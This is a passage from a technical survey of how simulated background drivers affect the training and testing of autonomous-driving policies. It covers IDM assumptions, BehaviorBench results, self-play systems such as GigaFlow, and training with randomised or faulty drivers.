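Real drivers are certainly less smooth than the IDM, but these two studies may overstate the difference. CARL uses recorded behaviour directly only at gaps below 5 m, where a small network trained on the I-24 data takes over. At longer gaps, it draws each disturbance evenly from −3 to 3 m/s², so a third of them are stronger than 2 m/s², whereas stronger accelerations are rarer in the recorded data. In addition, researchers calculate the I-24 accelerations from positions recorded by cameras. Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru (2026), in *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow*, warn that small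 errors in position from camera images become large errors in acceleration. Their warning concerns other datasets, but the same problem could explain some of the extreme I-24 values.

### Road capacity and the assumed time gap

Kumar and colleagues asked how many vehicles an hour a road could carry if vehicles driven by a learned policy replaced human drivers. They trained a car-following policy on 938 recordings from NGSIM, with a reward that balanced safety, comfort, speed and fuel use. One term in the reward was highest when the vehicle kept a chosen time gap T, so changing T could make the same policy follow closely or hang back. They then simulated a line of 100 cars behind one leader.

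With T at 1.5 seconds, capacity rose 7.5%, from 1,596 vehicles an hour when every driver was human to 1,716 when every vehicle used a learned policy. The gain was 0.8% when a quarter of the vehicles used the policy, 1.1% at half and 2.3% at three quarters, so most of the increase came when the last quarter of human drivers were replaced.

The "humans" were IDM drivers, all with the same time gap. When Kumar and colleagues gave the learned vehicles a mixture of time gaps, the results changed by more than the effect of automation:

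| Line of 100 vehicles | Average T | Capacity (vehicles an hour) |
|---|---|---|
| All human (IDM), T = 1.5 s | 1.5 s | 1,596 |
| All learned, T = 1.5 s | 1.5 s | 1,716 |
| All learned, 60% at 1 s, the rest at 1.5 or 2 s | 1.3 s | 1,773 |
| All learned, 60% at 1.5 s, the rest at 1 or 2 s | 1.5 s | 1,683 |
| All learned, a third each at 1, 1.5 and 2 s | 1.5 s | 1,632 |
| All learned, 60% at 2 s, the rest at 1 or 1.5 s | 1.7 s | 1,508 |

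If most of the learned vehicles keep a 2-second time gap, the road carries less traffic than it did with human drivers. Capacity also falls as the gaps become more varied, even when the average stays the same. In three of the all-learned lines, the average time gap is about 1.5 seconds, but capacity drops from 1,716 to 1,632 as the variation increases.

The study assumed a time gap of 1.5 seconds for human drivers and did not vary it. In the driving-simulator experiment described earlier, the middle 80% of people kept gaps of 1.0 to 2.4 seconds, a wider range than any in the table. If variety reduces capacity for people as it does for learned vehicles, real all-human traffic would carry fewer than 1,596 vehicles an hour, and the gain from automation would be larger than 7.5%. If people follow more closely than 1.5 seconds on average, the gain would be smaller. The 7.5% estimate depends on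 a driver model that the researchers did not check against the drivers in their recordings.

### Planners that count on courtesy

A planner's onboard driver model affects its choices in a similar way. *Interaction and Decision Making-aware Motion Planning using Branch Model Predictive Control* (2023) gives the example of a stationary vehicle trying to join a road where another car is approaching fast. If the planner assumes that the other driver will keep her speed, it waits for her to pass, and in heavy traffic it could wait indefinitely. If it uses a model in which she slows down for a merging car, it pulls out in front of her. The method limits how hard the planner can expect her to brake, so that the vehicle doesn't force its way in.

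In dense traffic, the planner has to count on some courtesy from other drivers. *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* (2021) points out that an over-cautious vehicle may never merge because it yields even to drivers who are trying to let it in, while an over-aggressive one may crash into drivers who don't intend to yield.

*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) compares five ways of using the same predictions. Every planner predicted other cars with a small version of SMART and chose its path by the same method. The background drivers followed a variant of the IDM and ranged from cooperative to uncooperative. Each planner made 20 attempts to merge from an on-ramp.

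| How the planner predicts the other driver | Collisions | Time to merge |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own plan | 10% | 11.5 s |
| Assumes it will follow its previous plan | 25% | 7.8 s |
| Predicts the single likeliest response to each possible path | 20% | 7.5 s |
| Predicts several responses, with fixed probabilities | 15% | 9.1 s |
| Predicts several responses, with probabilities that change as the merge unfolds | 0% | 8.3 s |

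The planner that ignored its own effect on others was slow. The next three took that effect into account, but they overestimated how likely the other driver was to yield. The last one could account for the benefit of edging forward to see how the other driver reacted, which would make its next prediction more certain. If she didn't slow down, it waited. Each planner had only 20 attempts, so the ranking is uncertain. A planner with a true collision rate of 14% would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 20 without a crash.

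The overconfidence probably arises because people mostly push in ahead of drivers who look willing to let them. Suppose 70% of drivers would make room, but people choose so well that 95% of the drivers they push in ahead of make room. A model trained on recordings of these merges will predict a 95% chance of yielding whenever the autonomous vehicle considers pushing in, even if no person would have pushed in ahead of that driver.

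Searching for the best path adds to the problem. A planner that compares hundreds of paths will tend to choose one that looks better than it is because the prediction is too optimistic.

Few researchers check the driver models inside such planners against real driving. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) tested a model from a well-known planner that relies on inverse reinforcement learning. They tried to fit the model to 5,581 left lane changes from the highD recordings and succeeded for 3,279. They then put each simulated driver in the situation it had learned from, with perfect knowledge of where every other car would go.

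Only 40% of the simulated drivers changed lanes as the person had. Another 27% hit another car, 15% left the road and 18% stayed in their lane. This was partly because the reward treated a fixed area around each car as dangerous. People changing lanes often moved into this area, so the fitted reward gave little weight to avoiding collisions, and the simulated driver then drove into the car ahead. A planner using this model might brake for collisions that no person would cause, or accelerate because it wrongly predicts that a car in the next lane will stay there.

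### How far ahead to trust a driver model

Errors in predicting another driver grow with the length of the plan. Wang, Fang and Zhang (2025), in *Heterogeneous Decision Making in Mixed Traffic*, analysed this mathematically for one autonomous vehicle and one human driver. The human has bounded rationality, which here means that she looks only a short time ahead and misses the best action by a random amount. The vehicle predicts her actions for L steps, plans its own, and relies on a learned estimate of how well things will go after that. The reward that it loses compared with the best possible plan is at most

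γ^L·μ_v + Σ (V_max + l·R_max)·γ^l·√E(l), summed over steps l = 1 to L.

The first term is the error μ_v in the learned estimate, which matters less in longer plans because γ is below 1. V_max and R_max are the largest possible total and single-step rewards. E(l) measures how far the predicted situation has drifted from the real one after l steps, so the second term grows with every step.

How quickly √E(l) grows depends on the kind of error. If the vehicle's predictions are always wrong in the same direction by an amount μ, √E(l) equals μ × l(l + 1)/2, which is 55μ after ten steps. If they are wrong by a random amount of typical size σ, it equals σ × √(l(l + 1)/2), or about 7σ after ten steps. Errors therefore build up much faster for a planner that always expects a little too much courtesy than for one that faces drivers who are merely erratic.

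Looking further ahead helps at first and then does harm. The researchers compare this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it too strongly. In one numerical example, halving the constant error in the driver predictions cut the reward lost by the vehicle and the human together by more than half, while halving the error in the learned long-term estimate made almost no difference. Better predictions of drivers therefore help more than a better estimate of the long term, at least under these assumptions.

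The formula gives an upper limit on the loss, so actual losses may be much smaller. The analysis also assumes that the human always knows what the vehicle will do next, so it allows for clumsy responses but not for a driver who fails to notice the vehicle's actions.

### When a simple driver model is good enough

A simple driver model does no harm if the policy would learn to make the same choices around more realistic drivers. This is often true of car-following, because the car behind has little influence on the car ahead. Kumar and colleagues could therefore train their policy behind recorded lead cars without losing much, if the recordings included enough hard braking.

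The same seems to hold for much of everyday driving. *SimScale* (2025) trained driving networks on simulated scenes with either replayed traffic or background drivers that reacted. On a benchmark of difficult situations, reacting drivers raised the score slightly, from 43.7 to 44.4 for one network and from 45.6 to 46.7 for a larger one, even though there were about 15% fewer scenes with reacting drivers.

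Siebinga and colleagues propose that a driver model inside a planner is good enough if the planner can still drive safely where the model differs from human behaviour. Researchers have to decide how much error is acceptable separately for each planner and situation, because an error that is harmless on an open road may be dangerous in a merge.

Even a simple model may behave differently in different simulators. *Purpose in the Machine* (Chen, Carley and colleagues, 2023) ran the same car-following models in SUMO and CityFlow, two simulators that researchers use to train traffic lights by reinforcement learning, and found different queues, speeds and waiting times. The study tested only whether the differences were greater than zero, which is nearly certain for two separate programs. Its traffic lights also followed a fixed timetable, so how much the differences would change a learned policy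 remains unknown.

A designer can check whether a merge needs a better driver model by estimating how often drivers miss a merging vehicle, then working out the best action at both ends of the plausible range. If the range is one in 50 to one in 500, the policy should wait at every rate, so a more precise estimate would not change its choice. If the range is one in 500 to one in 5,000, it includes the break-even point of about one in 1,000, and the best action differs between the two ends. The policy's choice then depends on a rate that nobody has measured, unless the designer trains it on drivers from across the whole range.

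## Does a policy trained with one kind of driver cope with another?

A researcher can test whether a policy has come to rely on the drivers it trained with by replacing them. Cornelisse and colleagues did this with their pure self-play policy. It collided in 1.0% of test scenes when copies of itself drove the other cars, and in 2.7% when the other cars replayed human recordings. Their policy trained to stay close to half an hour of human driving collided less often in both settings, but its rates were further apart, at 0.2% and 2.0%. Replayed cars cannot react, so some of the collisions with them were unavoidable.

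BehaviorBench, a benchmark that Distelzweig and colleagues published in May 2026, makes the same kind of swap with eight kinds of traffic and several planners.

### How BehaviorBench works

Each test starts from a nine-second scene in Waymo's recordings. The planner controls one vehicle and must reach a goal from the recording before time runs out. One of eight driver models moves the other cars, while pedestrians and cyclists follow their recorded paths. The eight are the IDM, a plain self-play policy, SMART, log replay, three versions of a reward-conditioned self-play policy (aggressive, normal and cautious), and a mixture of those three.

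There are two sets of 1,000 scenes, one of which is a random sample. For the other, Distelzweig and colleagues picked the scenes with the highest "interactivity". This is a weighted sum of how many other road users' paths crossed the human driver's, how often a collision was less than three seconds away, how much the driver braked and steered near others, how crowded the scene was and how far away the goal was. They halved the sum if the driver could reach the goal without turning or changing lanes.

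A planner scores zero in a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise its score is

0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × alignment with the lane + 0.3 × closeness to the lane's centre,

where each part runs from 0 to 1. The benchmark reports the average over all scenes, multiplied by 100.

One of the planners is PDM, a rule-based program that won a planning competition in 2023. It assumes that every other car will keep its current speed and direction for four seconds, generates 15 plans that follow the lane at different target speeds, and carries out the best one. It cannot change lanes. On nuPlan's Val14, the usual benchmark for planners, PDM scores 92 out of 100 when the other cars are IDM drivers.

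### The results

The table gives the results for the interactive scenes. The scores of the self-play policy and of the hybrid of PDM and self-play are averages over three training runs. The collision rates come from a single run.

| Background traffic | Realism of the traffic | Self-play policy: score | Self-play policy: at-fault collisions | PDM: score | Hybrid: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
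| Plain self-play | 0.64 | 59 | 0.5% | 29 | 74 |
| IDM | 0.67 | 45 | 4.0% | 24 | 57 |
| SMART | 0.74 | 47 | 4.6% | 30 | 63 |
| Log replay | 0.80 | 37 | 21.2% | 21 | 52 |
| Aggressive | 0.68 | 46 | 3.6% | 21 | 53 |
| Normal | 0.69 | 43 | 5.0% | 14 | 47 |
| Cautious | 0.68 | 40 | 5.1% | 8 | 39 |
| Mixture of styles | 0.68 | 43 | 5.0% | 13 | 45 |

The self-play policy did best among drivers like itself and worse among all other kinds. It caused seven to ten times as many collisions in every unfamiliar kind of traffic that could react. Even a collision rate of 0.5% per nine-second scene amounts to about one collision every half hour.

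Poor performance with unfamiliar drivers is not limited to policies trained by self-play. Distelzweig and colleagues used SMART, which learned from human recordings, as the planner. It caused collisions in 4.3% of scenes when SMART also drove the other cars, 14.3% with IDM drivers and 35.7% with cautious ones.

PDM's fall from 92 to between 8 and 30 has less to do with the drivers than with changes in scene difficulty and scoring rules. It drove among IDM drivers on nuPlan too, yet with the same kind of driver it scored 64 on BehaviorBench's random scenes and 24 on the interactive ones. In the interactive scenes with IDM traffic, it caused a collision in only 1.7% but reached its goal in just 25%, and it cannot reach a goal in another lane.

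### Crashes, delays and comfort

Because a crash and a late arrival both score zero, the scores alone are a poor measure of safety. Among IDM drivers, the self-play policy missed its goal in 20% of the interactive scenes but caused a collision in only 4%. In most of its other failures, it ran out of time or another car hit it. Among replayed cars, it missed its goal in 36% of scenes and caused a collision in more than half of those.

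Slow traffic can also lower a planner's score. The cautious drivers are penalised for exceeding 10 m/s, so a planner stuck behind one may not reach its goal in time. The self-play policy scored lower among cautious drivers than among IDM drivers, although it caused collisions about as often.

The comfort and lane-keeping terms also distort the scores. In scenes where it succeeded, the self-play policy scored only about 60 points, because it drove jerkily and strayed from the lane, while PDM scored about 95. The self-play policy's score of 59 among other self-play agents is therefore close to the most it could get with that driving style.

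At-fault collisions are better evidence that the policy depends on familiar drivers. But the 0.5% rate is only five collisions in 1,000 scenes, so the true at-fault collision rate in unfamiliar traffic could be as little as three or four times the rate in familiar traffic.

### Cars that cannot react and lights that are missing

The 21.2% collision rate among replayed cars almost certainly exaggerates the problem. Distelzweig and colleagues usually don't blame a planner when a replayed car hits it from behind, but they do blame it for hitting a replayed car that pulls out in front of it, even if a real driver would have seen the planner's vehicle and waited.

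IDM drivers react only to the car ahead, so one about to cross the planner's path at a junction may not slow down until the planner's vehicle is in front of her. A self-play policy has learned that other cars adjust to it from every direction, so some of its collisions with IDM drivers probably come from this limitation of the IDM. However, SMART's drivers can take account of cars from the side, and the policy caused slightly more collisions among them.

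BehaviorBench also has no traffic lights or stop signs. In a scene recorded at a signalled junction, both the simulated drivers and the planner may cross on what was a red light. Replayed cars still obey the original lights, so the planner may pull out in front of cars that had a green one. Nobody has reported how many of the collisions with replayed cars happened this way.

Adding traffic lights would remove this problem but could expose others. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained self-play policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with traffic lights, and tested them in the CARLA simulator. They inspected 110 red-light violations by one policy and attributed about 84% of them to a difference between the two simulators' rules. In the rest, the policy avoided the penalty for crossing the stop line at a red light by driving around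 the line through the oncoming lane, which the line did not cover.

Sisask and colleagues also found a failure that suggests their policies relied on other drivers to cooperate. When a policy pulled out to overtake while another car was approaching, both cars sometimes braked and stayed stopped. The simulator's own drivers could not resolve the standoff, and the policy did not give way. The policies became blocked in 17% of the test scenarios, although some of these cases involved tight turns rather than other drivers. CARLA also differs from the training simulator in its maps and physics, so the test cannot isolate the effect of the drivers.

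### More practice with the same drivers

Longer self-play training may not prepare a policy for a different kind of driver, even though it exposes the policy to more situations. Distelzweig and colleagues trained self-play policies for 10¹¹ steps, equivalent to about 300 years of driving, and tested them at intervals. A policy with a simple reward caused almost no collisions among copies of itself at any stage. Among IDM drivers, it caused about ten times as many throughout, with no steady improvement. The gap was wider still for a policy whose reward also covered comfort and lane-keeping. Copies of a policy become more skilled with training, but they do not start to behave like IDM drivers, so extra practice with them teaches the policy little about the IDM.

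*CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started from a reward-conditioned self-play policy that had also trained for 10¹¹ steps. On the interactive scenes, the policy scored 67 among plain self-play drivers, 59 among SMART drivers, 56 among replayed cars and 49 among IDM drivers, and it averaged 58.5 over all eight kinds of driver. A billion more steps of ordinary self-play raised the average only to 58.7, but cut at-fault collisions from 3.8% to 2.2% of scenes.

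The policy's main weakness was hesitation. It ran out of time in 23% of 8,000 test drives, far more often than it caused a collision. Wei and colleagues therefore wrote a procedure that returns to an earlier moment in a failed drive and lets the policy try again in five styles, from cautious to aggressive. The procedure keeps a retry only if it reaches the goal without causing another car to crash or leave the road, and does so again with fresh random numbers. The policy then learns to imitate these retries while driving in its normal style.

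With the same budget of a billion steps, this raised the average score to 66.6 and rescued 46% of the drives that had run out of time, compared with 5% for ordinary self-play. The gains were largest with replayed cars, IDM drivers and SMART's drivers, even though none of them were used in training. Much of this policy's dependence on familiar drivers may therefore have come from hesitating when the other car behaved unexpectedly.

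Setting the original policy to its aggressive style also raised the average score, from 58.5 to 69.9, with no further training. But at-fault collisions rose from 3.8% to 4.4%, so ranking policies by score alone would favor the more dangerous setting.

### A rule-based planner with a learned fallback

Distelzweig and colleagues' hybrid planner combines PDM's caution with the self-play policy's willingness to push in. At each step, it works as follows:

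1. PDM produces and scores its 15 plans.
2. If at least one plan avoids a collision, stays on the road and makes progress, the hybrid carries out the best of them.
3. If every plan scores zero, the hybrid takes the self-play policy's eight most probable actions and simulates each for one second, assuming that other cars keep their speed and direction.
4. It scores the eight outcomes for safety, progress, comfort and lane-keeping, and carries out the best action.

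The hybrid outperformed both of its components in almost every kind of traffic. Among IDM drivers, it caused collisions in 0.8% of interactive scenes, compared with 4.0% for the self-play policy, and reached its goal in 77%. Among replayed cars, the collision rate fell from 21.2% to 11.5%. On nuPlan, where PDM's plans are usually good enough, the hybrid performed about as well as PDM.

The checks in the last two steps catch many of the policy's mistakes without retraining, because they depend on where the other cars are, not on how its training partners behaved. But they work only over short periods. When Distelzweig and colleagues extended the one-second simulation, the hybrid's score on the interactive scenes declined, probably because a planner that assumes nobody will make room rejects most merges as too dangerous. The hybrid's scores also vary as much across kinds of traffic as the self-play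 policy's do, from 39 among cautious drivers to 74 among plain self-play drivers.

### Are the most realistic drivers the most useful?

The realism column in the table uses the 2024 version of Waymo's score, on which real recordings reach 0.80 and random movement 0.41. SMART scores closest to the recordings, and plain self-play drivers score lower than IDM drivers.

The realism score is a poor guide for choosing test traffic. The IDM, aggressive and cautious drivers all score 0.67 or 0.68, yet PDM scored 24, 21 and 8 with them, respectively. SMART's drivers are clearly more realistic than the IDM's, yet the self-play policy got nearly the same result with both. The realism score measures how closely drivers resemble recordings on average, but a test result depends on what they do when the planner gets in their way.

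The kind of traffic can also change which planner scores higher. On the random scenes, PDM scored 64 to the self-play policy's 58 among IDM drivers, but 55 to 58 among aggressive ones. On the interactive scenes, the order of the planners was almost the same whatever the traffic, and the two exceptions involved planners about one point apart. A researcher comparing planners on hard scenes could therefore use IDM traffic, which takes little compute, and get much the same ranking, but could not use it to estimate how often a planner will crash.

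BehaviorBench offers less evidence about training, because Distelzweig and colleagues did not train policies with each kind of traffic in turn. Jiang and colleagues did compare training partners, and found that a partner's realism did not reliably indicate how useful it was for training. Realism can also slow training. Cornelisse and colleagues point to earlier work that used SMART to keep self-play close to human behaviour and managed only a billion training steps, largely because SMART is slow to run. They used a much smaller network for the same purpose and trained their own policies for 20 billion steps.

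Training with several kinds of traffic may matter more than making one kind realistic. *DriveZero* (2026) trained one policy among a mixture of replayed and IDM cars, and another in which copies of the policy also drove up to ten of the surrounding vehicles. The two performed about equally well across six closed-loop evaluations, even though the self-play version received twice as many training updates.

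### Merging with drivers who do not respond

Game theory offers a way to train drivers together with some mathematical guarantees. In a potential game, a single function Φ tracks every player's interests. If driver i changes her policy from θ to θ′ while the others keep theirs, the change in her total reward J equals the change in Φ:

J_i(θ′) − J_i(θ) = Φ(θ′) − Φ(θ).

Training can then maximise Φ, and under certain assumptions it settles at a Nash equilibrium, where no driver could do better by changing only their own policy. Yan and Liu (2026) prove in *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that such a Φ exists if each driver's reward combines terms for their own driving, such as speed and comfort, with penalties for getting dangerously close to another driver, and both drivers in a pair receive the same penalty. Real drivers may not face equal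 risks, since a lorry driver has less to fear from a collision than a motorcyclist.

A policy at a Nash equilibrium is a best response to the other drivers in the game, but it may not cope with different ones. Yan and Liu therefore tested their policy with other drivers in a simulation where one vehicle merges from a ramp into a lane with four cars ahead of it and four behind. They trained one policy as a potential game in which all nine vehicles learned together, and another for the merging vehicle alone, among IDM drivers. They then ran each policy through 500 merges with three kinds of background driver. The table gives averages over five training runs.

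| Background drivers | Collisions, nine vehicles trained together | Collisions, trained among IDM drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Learned together | 0 in 500 | 0 in 500 |
| IDM | 0 in 500 | 0 in 500 |
| Constant speed | 15.4 in 500 | 15.6 in 500 |

Each policy coped with the other's training partners. This seems to contradict BehaviorBench, but merging into a single lane is a much narrower task than handling the junctions and turns in Waymo's recordings. Both kinds of partner also respond to danger, unlike the constant-speed drivers, whom Yan and Liu compare to distracted or uncooperative people. Both policies collided in about 3% of merges with the constant-speed drivers, and the two policies differed by one collision in 2,500 merges.

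The potential-game policy drove much more smoothly. Among drivers like those it trained with, it accelerated or braked at 0.5 m/s² on average, compared with 3.0 m/s² for the policy trained among IDM drivers.

The policies differed more in recorded traffic from the I-80 freeway in California. Over 100 merges, the potential-game policy had no collisions, while the policy trained among IDM drivers averaged 3.6. The human drivers in the recordings also had none, and they drove faster than both policies but left smaller gaps. Yan and Liu had matched the road layout and other details of their simulation to these recordings, so little besides the drivers changed in this test.

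### Real people among learned vehicles

The most direct way to replace simulated drivers is to put a person among the vehicles with learned policies. Researchers in Milan did this in a driving simulator with a moving cockpit and a wraparound screen, while SUMO controlled the surrounding traffic.

Previati, Mastinu and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic simulation with human in the loop*, trained a policy to cross a three-armed roundabout quickly among 40 vehicles that followed the IDM. People then drove through the roundabout, without knowing the shares, when 20% of the other vehicles used the learned policy and again when 80% did. On smoothness, six answers favoured the 80% traffic, four favoured the 20% traffic, and two reported no difference. On safety, three favoured each and six reported no difference. The answers on overall preference add up to 15 instead of 12, so the number of participants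 is unclear.

Ferrarotti, Luca and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles Interacting in a Roundabout*, modelled a real four-armed roundabout in Milan. They adjusted seven settings of SUMO's simulated drivers, including reaction time and the gap they accept when entering, until the simulated queues matched measured ones. In simulation, the average crossing time fell from 17.9 seconds when no vehicles used the learned policy to 15.3 seconds when all of them did. Ten people aged 22 to 33 then drove in traffic where 20% of vehicles used the policy and in traffic where 80% did. Eight felt safer in the 80% traffic, five found it smoother, four found it less smooth, and seven preferred it overall.

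These answers do not show that the learned vehicles drove well around people. In the 20% traffic, four out of five other vehicles followed SUMO's model of a human driver, so the participants were comparing the policy with that model rather than with real traffic. They may have preferred the 80% traffic because the simulated drivers behaved oddly.

Both studies asked for opinions and did not measure how hard the learned vehicles had to brake for a real person, or how often they misjudged one. Measuring rare misjudgements would take far more driving. In the 2023 study, each person drove through the roundabout six times. If 12 people took part, they made 72 passes in total, and a policy that hit a real driver once in every 100 passes on average would have had nearly an even chance of finishing without a collision.

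## Does training with varied or faulty drivers help?

A policy may learn to rely on the habits of the drivers it trains with, and one remedy is to vary those habits during training. Researchers have tried randomising the driver equations, giving learned drivers different rewards, making some drivers briefly unable to see, and training drivers to cause trouble on purpose. Variety has usually reduced crashes in unfamiliar traffic, though it has often made the policy drive somewhat more slowly or less smoothly. There is much less evidence on deliberately faulty drivers.

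### Random parameters in SUMO

Domain randomisation means drawing the simulator's settings at random during training, so that the policy cannot depend on one setting. *Autonomous vehicle decision and control through reinforcement learning with traffic flow randomization* (Lin, Xie and Liu, 2024) applied it to background drivers. The background cars followed the IDM and one of SUMO's lane-changing models. The simulator drew seven parameters for each car from bell curves when the car entered the road, and kept them fixed for the whole drive. The time gap T, for example, averaged 1 second and almost always fell between 0.5 and 1.5.

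The researchers trained policies for two tasks, merging from an on-ramp and driving on a two-lane freeway, in three kinds of traffic. Plain traffic used fixed settings, and randomised traffic used the bell curves. The third kind, which they call high-fidelity, came from the simulator LimSim, where every car near the autonomous vehicle plans a five-second path twice a second. LimSim's speeds and following distances closely resemble those in recordings of a real freeway. The table gives the share of 1,000 test drives that the vehicle completed without a collision.

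| Task and test traffic | Trained in plain traffic | Trained in high-fidelity traffic | Trained in randomised traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, plain | 98.5% | 76.4% | 91.6% |
| Merging, high-fidelity | 95.2% | 97.5% | 98.2% |
| Merging, randomised | 56.0% | 66.7% | 99.3% |
| Freeway, plain | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Freeway, high-fidelity | 98.9% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Freeway, randomised | 80.4% | 89.0% | 99.4% |

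The high-fidelity rows are the most informative, because neither the plain nor the randomised policy was trained in that traffic. Randomisation cut the failure rate in the merge from 4.8% to 1.8%. Training in high-fidelity traffic gave 2.5%, which is not reliably different from 1.8% over 1,000 drives, and took 3.5 hours of computing instead of one. Randomisation's advantage over plain training grew with traffic density. At the highest density, the policy trained in plain traffic succeeded in 66.5% of drives, while the randomised one stayed above 99%.

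Randomisation also had drawbacks. In plain merging traffic, the randomised policy failed more than five times as often as the policy trained in that traffic. In high-fidelity merging traffic, it crashed least but had the lowest average reward of the three policies. The reward penalises jerky driving and forcing the car behind to brake, so the policy probably merged safely but roughly. On the freeway, it drove 3–4% more slowly.

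The ranges Lin and colleagues chose are questionable. SUMO's setting for how eagerly a driver changes lanes to gain speed defaults to 1, but they drew it from a range of 0 to 100, centred on 50. Most of their random drivers were therefore far keener to change lanes than SUMO's default driver. Following distance varied much less. The middle 80% of drivers had a T between about 0.8 and 1.2 seconds, less than a third of the spread that Chen and colleagues measured among people in their driving simulator. All the background cars also drove at about 30 km/h, even on the freeway, and none ever failed to notice anything. No later study appears to have repeated the comparison.

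Researchers randomise the vehicles as well as the drivers. *SHRED* (2026) scales each simulated car's throttle, steering, acceleration and speed by factors between 0.5 and 1.5, and gives the policy these factors. Sisask and colleagues instead added small random errors to steering and acceleration without revealing them to their policies. Policies trained without these errors made no meaningful progress in the CARLA simulator.

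### GigaFlow's varied rewards

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used reward conditioning to vary the other drivers' priorities in GigaFlow, a system they built at Apple. The penalty for a collision ranges from 0 to 3 points, plus 0.1 points for each metre per second of speed, and the penalty for running a red light ranges from 0 to 1. As a result, some drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. The network receives the reward weights of the road user it is driving but not those of any other, so it has to drive without knowing the others' priorities.

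A training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a computer with eight graphics processors. At the quoted rate of under $5 per million km, the run costs less than $8,000. The roads are variants of eight synthetic maps, with up to 150 road users on each, and the training uses no recordings of human drivers.

The researchers then ran the finished policy on three outside benchmarks without further training:

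| Benchmark | Other cars | GigaFlow | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three tests | rule-based | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan Val14 | IDM | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | IDM along recorded paths | 99.2 | 94.3 or less |

GigaFlow had not trained with any of these drivers, so its scores are good evidence that a policy trained by self-play need not depend on its training partners. It collided in 187 of 44,097 Waymax scenes, and the researchers reviewed every collision and judged that it could have avoided five. But the cars in these benchmarks follow rules that make them attentive, so the scores are weak evidence of how it would handle distracted drivers.

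GigaFlow's most quoted result is that its vehicles averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, while American drivers average about 829,000 km between police-reported crashes. In the GigaFlow test, 50 copies of the policy drove among one another, all set to put safety first. The result measures how well careful copies of one policy drive together, which matters for a traffic simulator but not much for a car driving among human drivers.

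Cusumano-Towner and colleagues credit the variety of hidden goals and driving styles for part of the policy's robustness, and the scale of training for much of the rest. The policy learned to merge three streams of traffic reliably without lights only after about a trillion steps. They also credit a filter that discards the roughly 80% of training steps from which the policy would learn little. Without it, the policy levelled off at a clearly lower score on one CARLA test.

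Varied rewards may produce less variety in risk-taking than the wide range of collision penalties suggests. The researchers drew 200 random sets of weights, drove the same nuPlan scenes with each, and checked which weights best explained the differences between the resulting paths. The preferred position within the lane explained the most, followed by how close the driver had to get to a waypoint. The collision penalty was not among the top six. In everyday scenes, these drivers differ mainly in where they drive and how smoothly.

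### Repeating GigaFlow on a smaller scale

Sisask and colleagues used the same method to train networks a tenth of the size, each for 8–10 days on a single processor. Their policies scored 17–30 on the CARLA tests, where GigaFlow scored 92–99, and at best 96.4 on Waymax. The CARLA gap came largely from wrong turns, running off the road, and breaking rules at stop signs and red lights. The better of their two networks collided with other cars about as often as GigaFlow did.

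Their tests also show that simulated drivers trained with random reward weights, which penalised crashes more for some than for others, still all learned the same convention for who goes first, and that it differs from the human one. In 63 encounters, a car on a main road and a car on a side road would have collided if both had kept going. No collisions occurred, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, whereas a person driving it would expect to go first every time. Hiding the line that tells the side-road driver to give way changed the outcome in only one case. *SPACeR* (2025) names this kind of divergence from human behaviour as a main obstacle to using self-play policies on real roads.

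Reward conditioning does not guarantee that a policy copes with every driver either, as Wei and colleagues found with their starting policy among IDM drivers. Distelzweig and colleagues call the approach highly effective, but say that it needs an enormous amount of training and that the designer has to choose a distribution of rewards instead of a single one.

### Drivers who fail to see

Self-play on its own produces few human mistakes, because the surrounding traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves (*TerraZero*, 2026). PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a company's account of how it trains autonomous trucks, gives a driver drifting over while texting as an example of the danger, but copies of a good policy do not make that mistake.

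GigaFlow therefore adds faults by hand. Up to 5% of its drivers occasionally do not see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at arbitrary moments. Between faults they drive normally, and the policy controlling them has no information about the faults, so other drivers cannot predict the next one. The aim is to train a defensive driver that can stay safe without other people's cooperation. Training excludes the faulty drivers' own experience, presumably because a policy that learned from it would come to expect crashes with cars it could not see.

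GigaFlow combined these faults with the varied rewards and large-scale training, so its benchmark scores do not show how much the faulty drivers contributed.

Defensive driving has limits. In Sisask and colleagues' training traffic, about one driver in ten was careless, with a collision penalty below a tenth of the maximum. Pairs of careless drivers made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions, and 49% of collisions involved at least one careless driver. These figures imply that a pair with one careless driver was about three and a half times as likely to collide as a pair with none. When one driver was careless, how careful the other was made little difference.

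### Selfish and cooperative vehicles

Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, separate two qualities that people often run together. Aggressiveness is a trait that shows in what a driver does, such as speeding, while selfishness is a preference for one's own interests over other people's. They trained autonomous vehicles among human drivers of varying aggressiveness and gave the vehicles themselves a social preference, through the reward

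R = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other vehicles' reward.

At φ = 0 the vehicle is purely selfish, and at 90 degrees it counts only the reward to others. Suppose the vehicle loses 1 point by slowing down for a merging car, which gains 3. A selfish vehicle will not slow down. The weighted total becomes positive once tan φ exceeds 1/3, at about 18 degrees, so a vehicle with a slightly higher φ makes room. At 90 degrees it would give up 10 points to gain another driver a tenth of a point. Valiente and colleagues found that the best value of φ lies between the extremes.

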